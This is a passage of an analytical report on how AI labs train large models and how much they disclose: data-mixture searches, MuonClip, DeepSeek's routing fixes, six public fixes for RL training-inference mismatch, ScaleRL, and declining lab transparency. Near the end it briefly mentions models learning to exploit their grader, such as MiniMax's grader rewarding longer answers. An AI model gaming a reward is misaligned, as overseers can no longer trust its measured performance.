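where r₁ to rₙ are the shares of the n sources and the lab estimates the other constants from the proxy runs. A negative t means that more of that source lowers the loss on that test. Once it has a formula for each test, a computer can search millions of possible mixtures without training anything. The lab usually limits how often any source may repeat, then checks the winning mixture in a larger run.

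A made-up example with two sources shows what the search does. Let r be the share of code, with web text making up the rest, and suppose the fitted rules are

code loss = 1.0 + 0.8 × exp(−4r)

web loss = 2.5 + 0.1 × exp(2r)

Adding code to the mixture lowers the loss on code and slightly raises the loss on web text. If r is the share of code, the sum of the two losses is lowest where 3.2 × exp(−4r) equals 0.2 × exp(2r), which gives r = ln(16)/6, or 46% code. If the lab gives four times as much weight to the loss on web text, the best share falls to ln(4)/6, or 23%. The right mixture therefore depends on what the model is for, and a published mixture is most useful to readers who want the same kind of model.

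Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a proxy model with about a thirtieth of the final model's parameters, trained on about a thirtieth of the tokens, needs about a thousandth of the compute. One hundred such runs use about a tenth of the final run's compute. If the final run costs $100 million, the proxies cost about $10 million, which a rival saves if it can use the published result.

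The saving looks smaller as a share of a whole project. In Cottier's formula for copying GPT-3, a top lab used twice as much compute in total as the final run, and a less experienced team used five times as much as the final run. Saving a tenth of the final run's compute would cut the top lab's total by 5% and the less experienced team's by 2%. Running the proxies on the same chips would delay a two-month run by only about six days.

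So secret data proportions alone are unlikely to keep a rich rival months behind. Building the data sources is probably harder, and the proportions are of little use to a lab without equivalent material. DeepSeek, for example, brought in more subject experts to define what counts as good data in each field, and collected many images paired with code and many recordings of people or programs using computers.

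Proxy runs can also mislead. DeepSeek says that for V4.1-Flash it considered how whole collections of data work together, as well as the quality of individual samples, which small experiments measure. It removed text written by weaker models and poor machine translations because it thought they mostly reword existing information and may do harm over a long run. A short proxy run might end before that harm appears. To address this, DeepSeek ran a sequence of tests with increasing model size and amounts of data, which it calls a scaling ladder. It doesn't publish the results from each test.

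### MuonClip, a stability fix explained in full

After each batch, training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. AdamW, the standard optimiser for years, sets the step size separately for each weight. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in a 2024 blog post, works on a whole matrix of weights at once.

Muon keeps a running average, M, of recent gradients for a weight matrix. M can be split into three parts, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the update in each of several independent directions. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to about one and applies UVᵀ, so the weaker directions are updated about as much as the strong ones. It approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Moonshot adopted Muon because models trained with it learn more from the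 same number of tokens.

Moonshot then ran into trouble with models of more than 100 billion parameters, according to *QK-Clip*, a post by a member of the Kimi team. The problem was in attention, the part of the model that decides which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives every pair of tokens a score:

s = (W_q x) · (W_k y)

Here x and y represent the two tokens, and W_q and W_k are weight matrices that the head learns. The formula omits a fixed scaling factor. The head raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total to get the share of attention that each token receives. If one token's score is 20 points higher than another's, it receives about 485 million times as much attention.

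The model keeps x and y at a steady size, so scores can explode only if W_q or W_k keeps growing. The *QK Clip* post explains that exploding scores waste one head at best, and at worst cause sudden jumps in the gradients and the run collapses. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot saw the problem in a trial model that used 9 billion parameters per token. The largest scores in that model passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese study notes.

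MuonClip is Muon plus a correction called QK-Clip. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) sets out how it works. After each training step, the software checks the highest score that each head produced. If it is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software calculates

γ = τ / highest score

and multiplies both W_q and W_k for that head by √γ. Since the score depends on the product of the two, it shrinks by γ. Suppose a head reaches 400. Then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the software halves both matrices and the same pair of tokens would now score 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they are. (K2's heads share part of the W_k calculation. The rule leaves the shared part alone and applies the whole of γ to the matching part of W_q.) Later in the run, the scores stayed below 100 without help and the correction stopped acting.

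*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot used this fix to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. The fix takes a few lines of code, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as an option alongside Muon in public training software. DeepSeek also used Muon for V4, citing the original blog post and Moonshot's work on scaling it up. Both labs had used Muon to train their largest models less than two years after that post.

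For K3, Moonshot later switched to Per-Head Muon, which treats each attention head as a separate matrix. Outsiders have tested the idea on small models, with conflicting results. In *T-MUON* (2026), the per-head version beat standard Muon at every size tested and needed 12 to 16% fewer steps to reach the same loss in one family of models. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) found that separating only the three main attention matrices worked better than also separating the heads within them. The two results conflict directly, because T-MUON's version of standard Muon already separated those three matrices. This may partly be because one study made all the methods take steps of equal size, while the other chose a learning rate for each.

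Small experiments have therefore not settled whether Per-Head Muon is better. Moonshot published what it used at 2.8 trillion parameters, which gave its rivals information that would have been expensive to get themselves.

### Fixes that work for unknown reasons

DeepSeek had serious stability problems training V4. Going back to an earlier checkpoint let training continue, but the loss spikes returned. Its engineers noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and they found two remedies.

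DeepSeek called the first method Anticipatory Routing. Normally the router and the rest of the model both use the latest weights. This method instead chooses the experts for step t with weights from a slightly earlier step, t − Δt, while the rest of the model uses the current ones. This breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the model. To avoid loading two copies of the model, the software fetches the data for step t early, chooses the experts then and stores the choices. Because the method adds about 20% to training time while it is on, DeepSeek wrote a detector that responds to a spike by rolling the run back a short way and switching the method on temporarily.

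The second remedy limits the numbers inside each expert. SwiGLU, the function that experts use to process their inputs, multiplies two parts. DeepSeek kept one part between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. It credits the technique to a 2025 OpenAI publication, so in this case a frontier lab's publication helped an open-weight competitor.

DeepSeek says the reason these remedies work "remains an open question for now". V4.1-Flash, which kept the cap, trained on 45 trillion tokens with no instability, though it is also much smaller than V4-Pro.

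Nobody understands why these two fixes work, but they are not tacit knowledge, because both fit on a page and another lab can copy them exactly. Nobody can yet write down when they will fail, so a team that changes its router or its optimiser has to find out by trying. People who have watched many such runs may well guess better than others.

### Hardware faults, silent bugs and the decision to restart

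A broken chip usually stops the run, which makes the fault easy to notice. Public tools now handle many of these failures, as they did most of the interruptions to Llama 3 405B. Advice on spreading a model across many chips is also public. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* describes a free manual that draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips.

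Moonshot also released working software. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, counts six engineering projects under permissive licences, including the code that distributes K3's experts across chips. Combining such components into a training system still takes a good deal of work. Rots tested many of the same components against simpler versions and got matching results, but they don't yet form a system that can train across several machines.

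Bugs that don't stop the run can do more damage. Both Hugging Face's manual and Tunstall's lecture mention a subtle error in tensor parallelism, the technique of splitting one layer's calculations across several chips. The loss can keep falling despite the error, but slightly less than it should. A team needs to know what the loss curve should look like to notice this, either from a smaller model or from memory.

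The team then has to decide how far back to go. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which makes at least 350,000 steps. Going back 1,000 steps wastes no more than 0.3% of the run, so it makes sense to let software decide quickly. Restarting from scratch at the halfway point wastes half the run. DeepSeek has outlined its automatic response to spikes, but hasn't published how it would decide to abandon a run, which is probably the decision where a senior engineer's judgement matters most.

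### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

OpenAI discloses far less than any of these developers. OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, its largest model yet and said that the company had scaled up pretraining and used "new supervision techniques", but gave no detail about either. In April the company published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had worked on the model.

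The conversation was mostly about how the work had gone. According to a summary by ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, the team did several large test runs before the final one, monitored many statistics besides the loss, and kept improving both the training method and the computer systems during the final run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4.

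During the run, the team also found a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software library that most AI labs use. The error appeared rarely but kept coming back. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes the result as silent errors that took a lot of work to isolate. A competitor would need only the finding, which can be stated in one sentence, and hardly any of the work behind it.

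By the end, according to Weights & Biases, OpenAI had a system that would let far fewer people retrain GPT-4. This may be a sign that know-how is easy to reuse once someone has it. Meta's copy of GPT-3 lends some support to this, since Meta made it with less than half as many core staff as OpenAI and without OpenAI's code. But the GPT-4 estimate covers people inside OpenAI, using tools the company had just worked hard to improve, so it doesn't show how many people an outside team would need.

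More likely, much of what OpenAI's engineers learned from GPT-4 had ended up in the company's code. That would make it withheld knowledge, which a leak could pass on in full but a departing engineer could only partly rebuild from memory. GPT-4 was also two years old by then. While training GPT-4.5, the team had to change the software and track down new bugs, so most of the know-how for the newest model was probably still in their heads.

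## Reinforcement learning runs that collapse, and how the fixes became public

Small numerical errors that give little warning can ruin a reinforcement learning run. They are similar to the PyTorch bug that OpenAI's engineers tracked down while training GPT-4.5. Between June and October 2025, six groups outside the frontier labs published ways to deal with them, so outsiders can trace this know-how from the first symptom to the fixes in free software.

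### Two programs that should agree

RL updates a model's weights using its own graded attempts at tasks. Writing the attempts takes a lot of computing time, so labs usually do it with an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly. A separate training engine calculates the updates. Both engines load the same weights, so in theory they give each token the same probability.

In practice the probabilities differ slightly because the two engines add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. Most of the differences are tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that one engine treated as certain and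 the other as impossible.

The updates assume that the attempts came from the model in the training engine. If the probabilities differ, the software is learning from the attempts of a slightly different model. The disagreement on one token is the ratio

r = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

and the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If every token's ratio were 1.001, an excess of 0.1%, a response of 10,000 tokens would have a ratio of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they were random, about 0.1% in size and unbiased, the total would typically be off by only about 10%. The dangerous cases are errors that lean one way and single tokens on which the engines disagree badly.

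Many RL methods avoid multiplying all the token ratios together by weighting each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, showed that this amounts to replacing the product with 1 plus the sum of each ratio's difference from 1. The approximation is accurate while that sum is small, but in the example above the sum is 10, so it gives 11 instead of 22,000.

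Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also split the ratio into two factors. The first is the numerical mismatch between the engines. The second is staleness, which arises because the weights change between when the model writes an attempt and when it is trained on that attempt. Labs accept some staleness because it keeps their chips busy.

### Six fixes in five months

MiniMax, a Chinese open-weight developer, ran into the mismatch while training a 456-billion-parameter model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the model's reward stopped growing. The team compared the two engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer, which turns the model's internal signals into token probabilities. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from somewhere above 0.9 to above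 0.99, and the reward began to rise. The problem had not appeared in smaller models of a conventional design, so the usual test runs on such models might have missed it.

In July, the Qwen team published a fix aimed mainly at staleness. The team had been using GRPO, a method from DeepSeek that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. GRPO also clips, which means it ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reported that large GRPO runs often collapsed for good. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings did not rescue them, although this had usually worked for OPT-175B in pretraining.

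Their replacement, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. With a constant excess of 0.1%, s is 1.001 however long the response is. Qwen set the upper limit at 1.0004, so GSPO would ignore that response if it had scored above average. GSPO ignored about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same compute.

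Qwen's explanation of why GSPO works may be partly wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test that kept GSPO's clipping but removed its weighting by the ratio. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the clipping. Other labs could use GSPO before anyone had settled why it worked, as they could with DeepSeek's remedies for loss spikes.

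Yao and Liu's group took a simpler approach in August. They multiplied each token's update by its ratio, which corrects for the mismatch, but capped the ratio so that no single token could dominate. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 5 has its update multiplied by 2 instead. The later conference version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this also stabilised training when the inference engine used much less precise numbers to save time.

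Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, explained in September why even a single inference engine can give different answers to the same prompt. The engine processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. The company's researchers gave a Qwen model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

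They rewrote the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. This also let them make the two engines agree exactly. An RL run with no correction for the mismatch between the engines collapsed. Both a run with exact agreement and a run that corrected for the mismatch by weighting trained smoothly, so exact agreement wasn't essential in that test.

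Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse, because two experts may be nearly tied and a rounding error can decide which one handles a token. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training and inference engines chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Their fix records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training. It roughly halved the mismatch, bringing it close to that of a model without experts.

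In the mathematics tests, all three GRPO runs without the fix collapsed, after 60, 105 and 120 steps. None of the runs with it collapsed within the 180-step limit. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, the fix raised the score from 31.8 to 38.6.

Also in October, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to the number format. Most labs train with BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.001. Switching formats takes a few lines of code, and they found that it made training more stable across several algorithms and model families. FP16 cannot hold very large or very small numbers, so it needs the scaling factor that OPT-175B's engineers had watched closely.

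| Fix | Published | Who published it | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit output layer | June 2025 | MiniMax, an open-weight developer | Did not prevent collapse by itself in other groups' tests |
| Whole-response ratio (GSPO) | July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen team, an open-weight developer | Ignores far more of the generated text |
| Capped token ratio | August 2025 | Researchers including Yao (University of California, San Diego) and Liu (Microsoft Research) | About 25% more training compute |
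| Batch-invariant inference | September 2025 | Thinking Machines, a start-up | 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload |
| Replayed expert routing | October 2025 | Peking University and Xiaomi, an open-weight developer | 3.45% more time per token |
| FP16 | October 2025 | Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore | Narrower range of numbers |

None of the six came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they use some ideas from those labs, dating from years when the labs published more. The clipping rule in GRPO and GSPO comes from PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and DeepMind researchers were already capping ratios in 2018.

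The fixes spread within weeks. Yao and colleagues posted their fix on 5 August, and by 22 August they had listed at least four public RL packages that had added it. Thinking Machines released its routines with its post on 10 September. Twelve days later, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang, a widely used inference engine, had a mode built on them.

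### What researchers still dispute

More than a year later, researchers still disagree about the cause. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary runs with runs in which the two engines agree exactly, and identifies mismatch alone as a significant trigger of collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as growing during training as the updates become noisier. It proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer, which it found to be a reliable early warning. Both could be right, since noisy updates may turn a harmless mismatch into a harmful one.

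Replay, which forces the training engine to use recorded experts, also makes it optimise a slightly different model from the one that will run later. Zheng, Lin and colleagues pointed this out in December 2025, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the updates. The same Qwen researchers had earlier presented GSPO as making replay unnecessary. But in tests of a token-by-token method, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, they found replay essential whenever the software made several updates from one batch.

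The engineering has kept improving. *Detent* (2026) names four systems that make the training and inference engines agree exactly, and describes a way to get batch-invariant generation at close to normal speed. But the rounding problem returns when labs move to lower-precision number formats, and *miniTE* (2026) addresses the resulting mismatch in RL with 4-bit numbers.

### ScaleRL and the ceiling on a recipe

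A stable run can still be a poor use of compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied which choices matter at scale. The team, from Meta, four universities and a start-up, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Even at about $2 per GPU-hour, the rate for MiniMax's RL run on older chips, the study would have cost at least $800,000.

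Khatri and colleagues trained most of their models on mathematics problems and tracked the share of 1,000 unseen problems that each model solved. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C hours of compute and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run that uses four times C_mid gets 16/17 of the possible gain, or 94%. Doubling its compute raises that to 98%.

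The distinction between ceiling and speed affects whether money can replace know-how, because a lab can make up for a slow recipe by buying more compute, but not for a low ceiling. Starting from a common baseline, Khatri and colleagues found that the 32-bit output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. GSPO and MiniMax's CISPO also gave higher ceilings than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model raised the ceiling too. Letting generation continue during updates mainly made learning faster, and the way the software scaled the rewards made little difference.

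The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even removing the 32-bit output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests, though the layer still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. So a lab probably doesn't need every trick, but one that lacks several may hit a low ceiling without knowing that a better recipe exists.

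They also used the curve to forecast a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half. A follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports more limited success with such forecasts, which were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. It also reports that the plateau appears only late, beyond the reach of most academic budgets, so a lab with enough chips to run past that point still learns things that smaller groups can't.

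### Longer tasks in 2026

Khatri and colleagues left agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, to future work. Agent training adds new sources of mismatch between the two engines. An agent writes a command, reads the result and writes another. The software may rebuild the whole exchange as text before training on it, and that text can split into different tokens from the ones the model produced. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer terminal, describes avoiding this by keeping the model's exact tokens. The software also excludes the tool's output from the update, so the model learns only from its own actions.

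*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a public RL package that records tokens, probabilities and expert choices throughout a multi-step episode. Its developers warn that replaying the recorded expert choices may help only a little when generation and training run at the same time, because staleness and other differences remain. *Stale but Stable* (2026) used mathematics problems to measure the effect of staleness with expert replay on. When the lag between generation and training grew from one to eight, GRPO's best score fell from 31.8 to 29.6, and GSPO's from 34.0 to 33.1.

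Researchers have also begun to study training an agent on one kind of task after another. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage because token-level methods can become unstable over long episodes. Fourteen months after Qwen published GSPO, it had become a standard method that other researchers could use while studying other questions.

### What remains undisclosed

Labs have published much less about how they choose tasks, design rewards and order training stages. MiniMax disclosed more than most. It used nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems, several thousand software engineering tasks and 25,000 general requests. It kept only mathematics problems that a strong model solved on some attempts but on fewer than 90%. The team started training with tasks that simple rules could grade, then gradually mixed in general requests graded by another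 model.

That grading model gave higher scores to longer answers even when shorter ones were better. MiniMax could not fix this in advance, so during the run it watched for answers getting longer without getting better, and adjusted the grader in response. The report doesn't give the thresholds that triggered an adjustment or the amount of each task type used at each stage. Another lab could copy the general plan but would have to work out those details itself.

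The frontier labs disclose much less about their current models. A competitor would want to know at least the following:

- which tasks they use, in what proportions, and which ones they tried and dropped
- how they grade work that has no single right answer, and how they stop models from exploiting the grader
- the order of the training stages, and the signs that tell them to move on
- how they divide compute between kinds of task, and when they stop a run
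- which large runs failed, and why

Most of this know-how could be written down, so it is withheld knowledge. Spotting a reward that a model will learn to exploit may be closer to tacit knowledge, since people probably get better at it by watching models exploit rewards. Qwen found that once training was stable, models that began RL from different sets of example answers reached similar final scores, which suggests that some stages of training matter less than they seem to.

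### Whether the open literature has caught up

The public record does not show whether open-weight labs and academics have caught up on RL engineering or have only published solutions to problems that the frontier labs had already solved.

OpenAI's timing favours the second account, at least for stability. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 was on sale before MiniMax published the first of the six fixes. So OpenAI must have been able to keep large runs stable by then. Public evidence doesn't show whether it found similar fixes or avoided the problem in this form by writing its two engines to give matching results from the start.

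But DeepSeek, like OpenAI, ran RL before any of the fixes appeared, using about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. Even if OpenAI had a private solution when it released o1-preview in September 2024, outsiders published several of their own within nine to thirteen months, and by late 2026 anyone could download them. Numerical stability is therefore unlikely to explain much of today's lag, although it may have contributed in 2025.

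The argument that open-weight developers can catch up is much weaker for tasks and rewards than for training fixes. Academics can study rounding errors with a public model and a modest number of chips, and a lab gives away little by publishing a fix. A large collection of well-graded tasks costs far more to build, and some labs pay outside experts to help make them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that labs with less compute will probably still have to build their own RL environments and do the training themselves, even if they can learn from a stronger model's outputs. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying published methods has not removed their need to experiment.

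## How leading labs stopped publishing their methods

The frontier labs used to publish much more. Open-weight developers still rely on the clipping rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and Meta took most of its settings for OPT-175B from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and explained almost nothing about how it had trained the model.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

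OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes the training method in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. The company withheld the model's size and structure, the chips and compute used, how it built the dataset, and the details of the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

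The report does contain one substantial finding about training. OpenAI's engineers fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. They used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. With models of up to a thousandth of its compute, they also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own and did not print the constants. Readers learned that such forecasts work at this scale, without learning how much compute the run had taken.

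Outsiders tried to work out the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, applied older scaling laws to a guess at the model's size and arrived at about 28 trillion training tokens, 20 times the largest reported dataset. Nobody could tell from OpenAI's report whether the company had found that much text or the guess was wrong.

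### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind restricted its publications later and less completely. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic and now required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

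The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Their accounts establish that the publication rules exist, but not how many papers they have delayed.

Some of the papers DeepMind held back would not have helped a rival train a better model. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists two kinds that the company blocked outright: papers with sensitive details of its Gemini models, and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds a third, research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Only the Gemini details are know-how about training, while blocking unflattering comparisons protects Google's reputation.

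### Safety documents with little about training

Frontier labs still release their models with documents, sometimes very long, that are usually called system cards or model cards. The one OpenAI attached to the GPT-4 report covers risks such as bias, disinformation and cyberattacks. Readers can learn from these cards how a lab tested its model for dangerous abilities, but very little about how to build a similar one.

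Labs sometimes publish even their safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later (Fortune, 2025). *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although anyone could download the weights.

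### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. Their latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assesses 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, compute and training stages. The rest cover the model itself and how people use it.

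Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, while IBM earned all 34. OpenAI and Anthropic still finished in the middle of the overall ranking because they disclose much more about testing and use.

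| Developer | Model assessed in 2025 | Change in score since 2024 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | o3 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | Llama 4 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | −37 | The researchers |

These falls are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter. Fewer companies took part than in 2024, when 14 submitted reports. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

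The index also doesn't show what changed when OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, because its first edition came out seven months later. That edition's average score was 37, slightly below the 2025 average.

A company with a low score may still publish methods that competitors can learn from. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) classes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" despite their open weights, and the three average just 30 points. Yet DeepSeek published GRPO and Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, both of which other labs have used for RL. The upstream indicators include water use, carbon emissions and the pay of data workers, but none directly covers learning rates, stability fixes or failed runs. The scores for OpenAI and Anthropic are still informative, because a company that earns 3 upstream points or fewer must be withholding most of the information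 the index covers about its data, compute and methods.

### Counting papers

Another way to measure openness is to count research papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics.

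The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk areas the researchers searched for, such as medicine, finance and persuasion.

Publications also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the reports of stricter review, but it may also reflect DeepMind's shift from pure research to building Gemini. Output fell at several of the universities too, so corporate secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind's policy matters more to the public record than a similar policy at another lab would. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors and counted 969 papers for Google and DeepMind together, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.

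The study can't show how much the companies published about training, because it sorted only the safety papers by topic, about 16% of the companies' output. The alignment category also includes some training methods, such as RLHF, so a lab that publishes mainly on safety may still be publishing useful know-how.

Paper counts also don't reflect how much each paper matters. For example, the dataset lacks the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Its absence barely changes the count, but a lab trying to copy ChatGPT would have found that paper more useful than dozens of others.

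Public research also shrinks when researchers move into industry. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists to study AI researchers' moves to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Those who moved published less afterwards. The economists estimate the total loss at roughly 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

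So public knowledge was already smaller than it would otherwise have been when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. But the estimate covers large technology firms in general, and most of the missing papers may have been unrelated to training large models. It also does not count what the researchers who moved discovered and kept inside their new companies.

### Why labs withhold their methods, and what it costs

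Competition is the most common reason given for withholding methods, both in OpenAI's report and in the accounts from DeepMind. A published method lets rivals skip the experiments behind it, including those that failed.

The risk of misuse is a weaker reason to withhold training methods than to withhold weights. Someone who downloads a model's weights can misuse them at once, but someone who reads a training recipe still has to pay for the training run. Secrecy about methods therefore mainly keeps them from other companies and from governments. A lab might want this if it worries about the overall speed of AI development. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in November 2026 for redacting evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying the material could accelerate other developers.

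Secrecy also makes the labs' claims harder to check. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, outsiders measuring how far open-weight models lag can't correct for training on material similar to the tests.

Trade secrets also complicate safety reviews. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that until at least 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies particularly feared that reviewers working inside the labs would take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once.

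Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, although it keeps a right to approve reports by new reviewers. OpenAI said it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that lets reviewers publish confidential details without a lab's consent.

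Secrecy may make recruitment harder too, because researchers build their reputations on papers. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers who join a secretive lab give up this way of attracting their next employer. That may benefit the lab, because its rivals will find it harder to tell which of its staff to hire.

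### What still gets out

Frontier labs still publish some of their methods. DeepSeek credited one of its fixes for unstable training to a 2025 OpenAI publication, and safety papers continue to describe some post-training methods.

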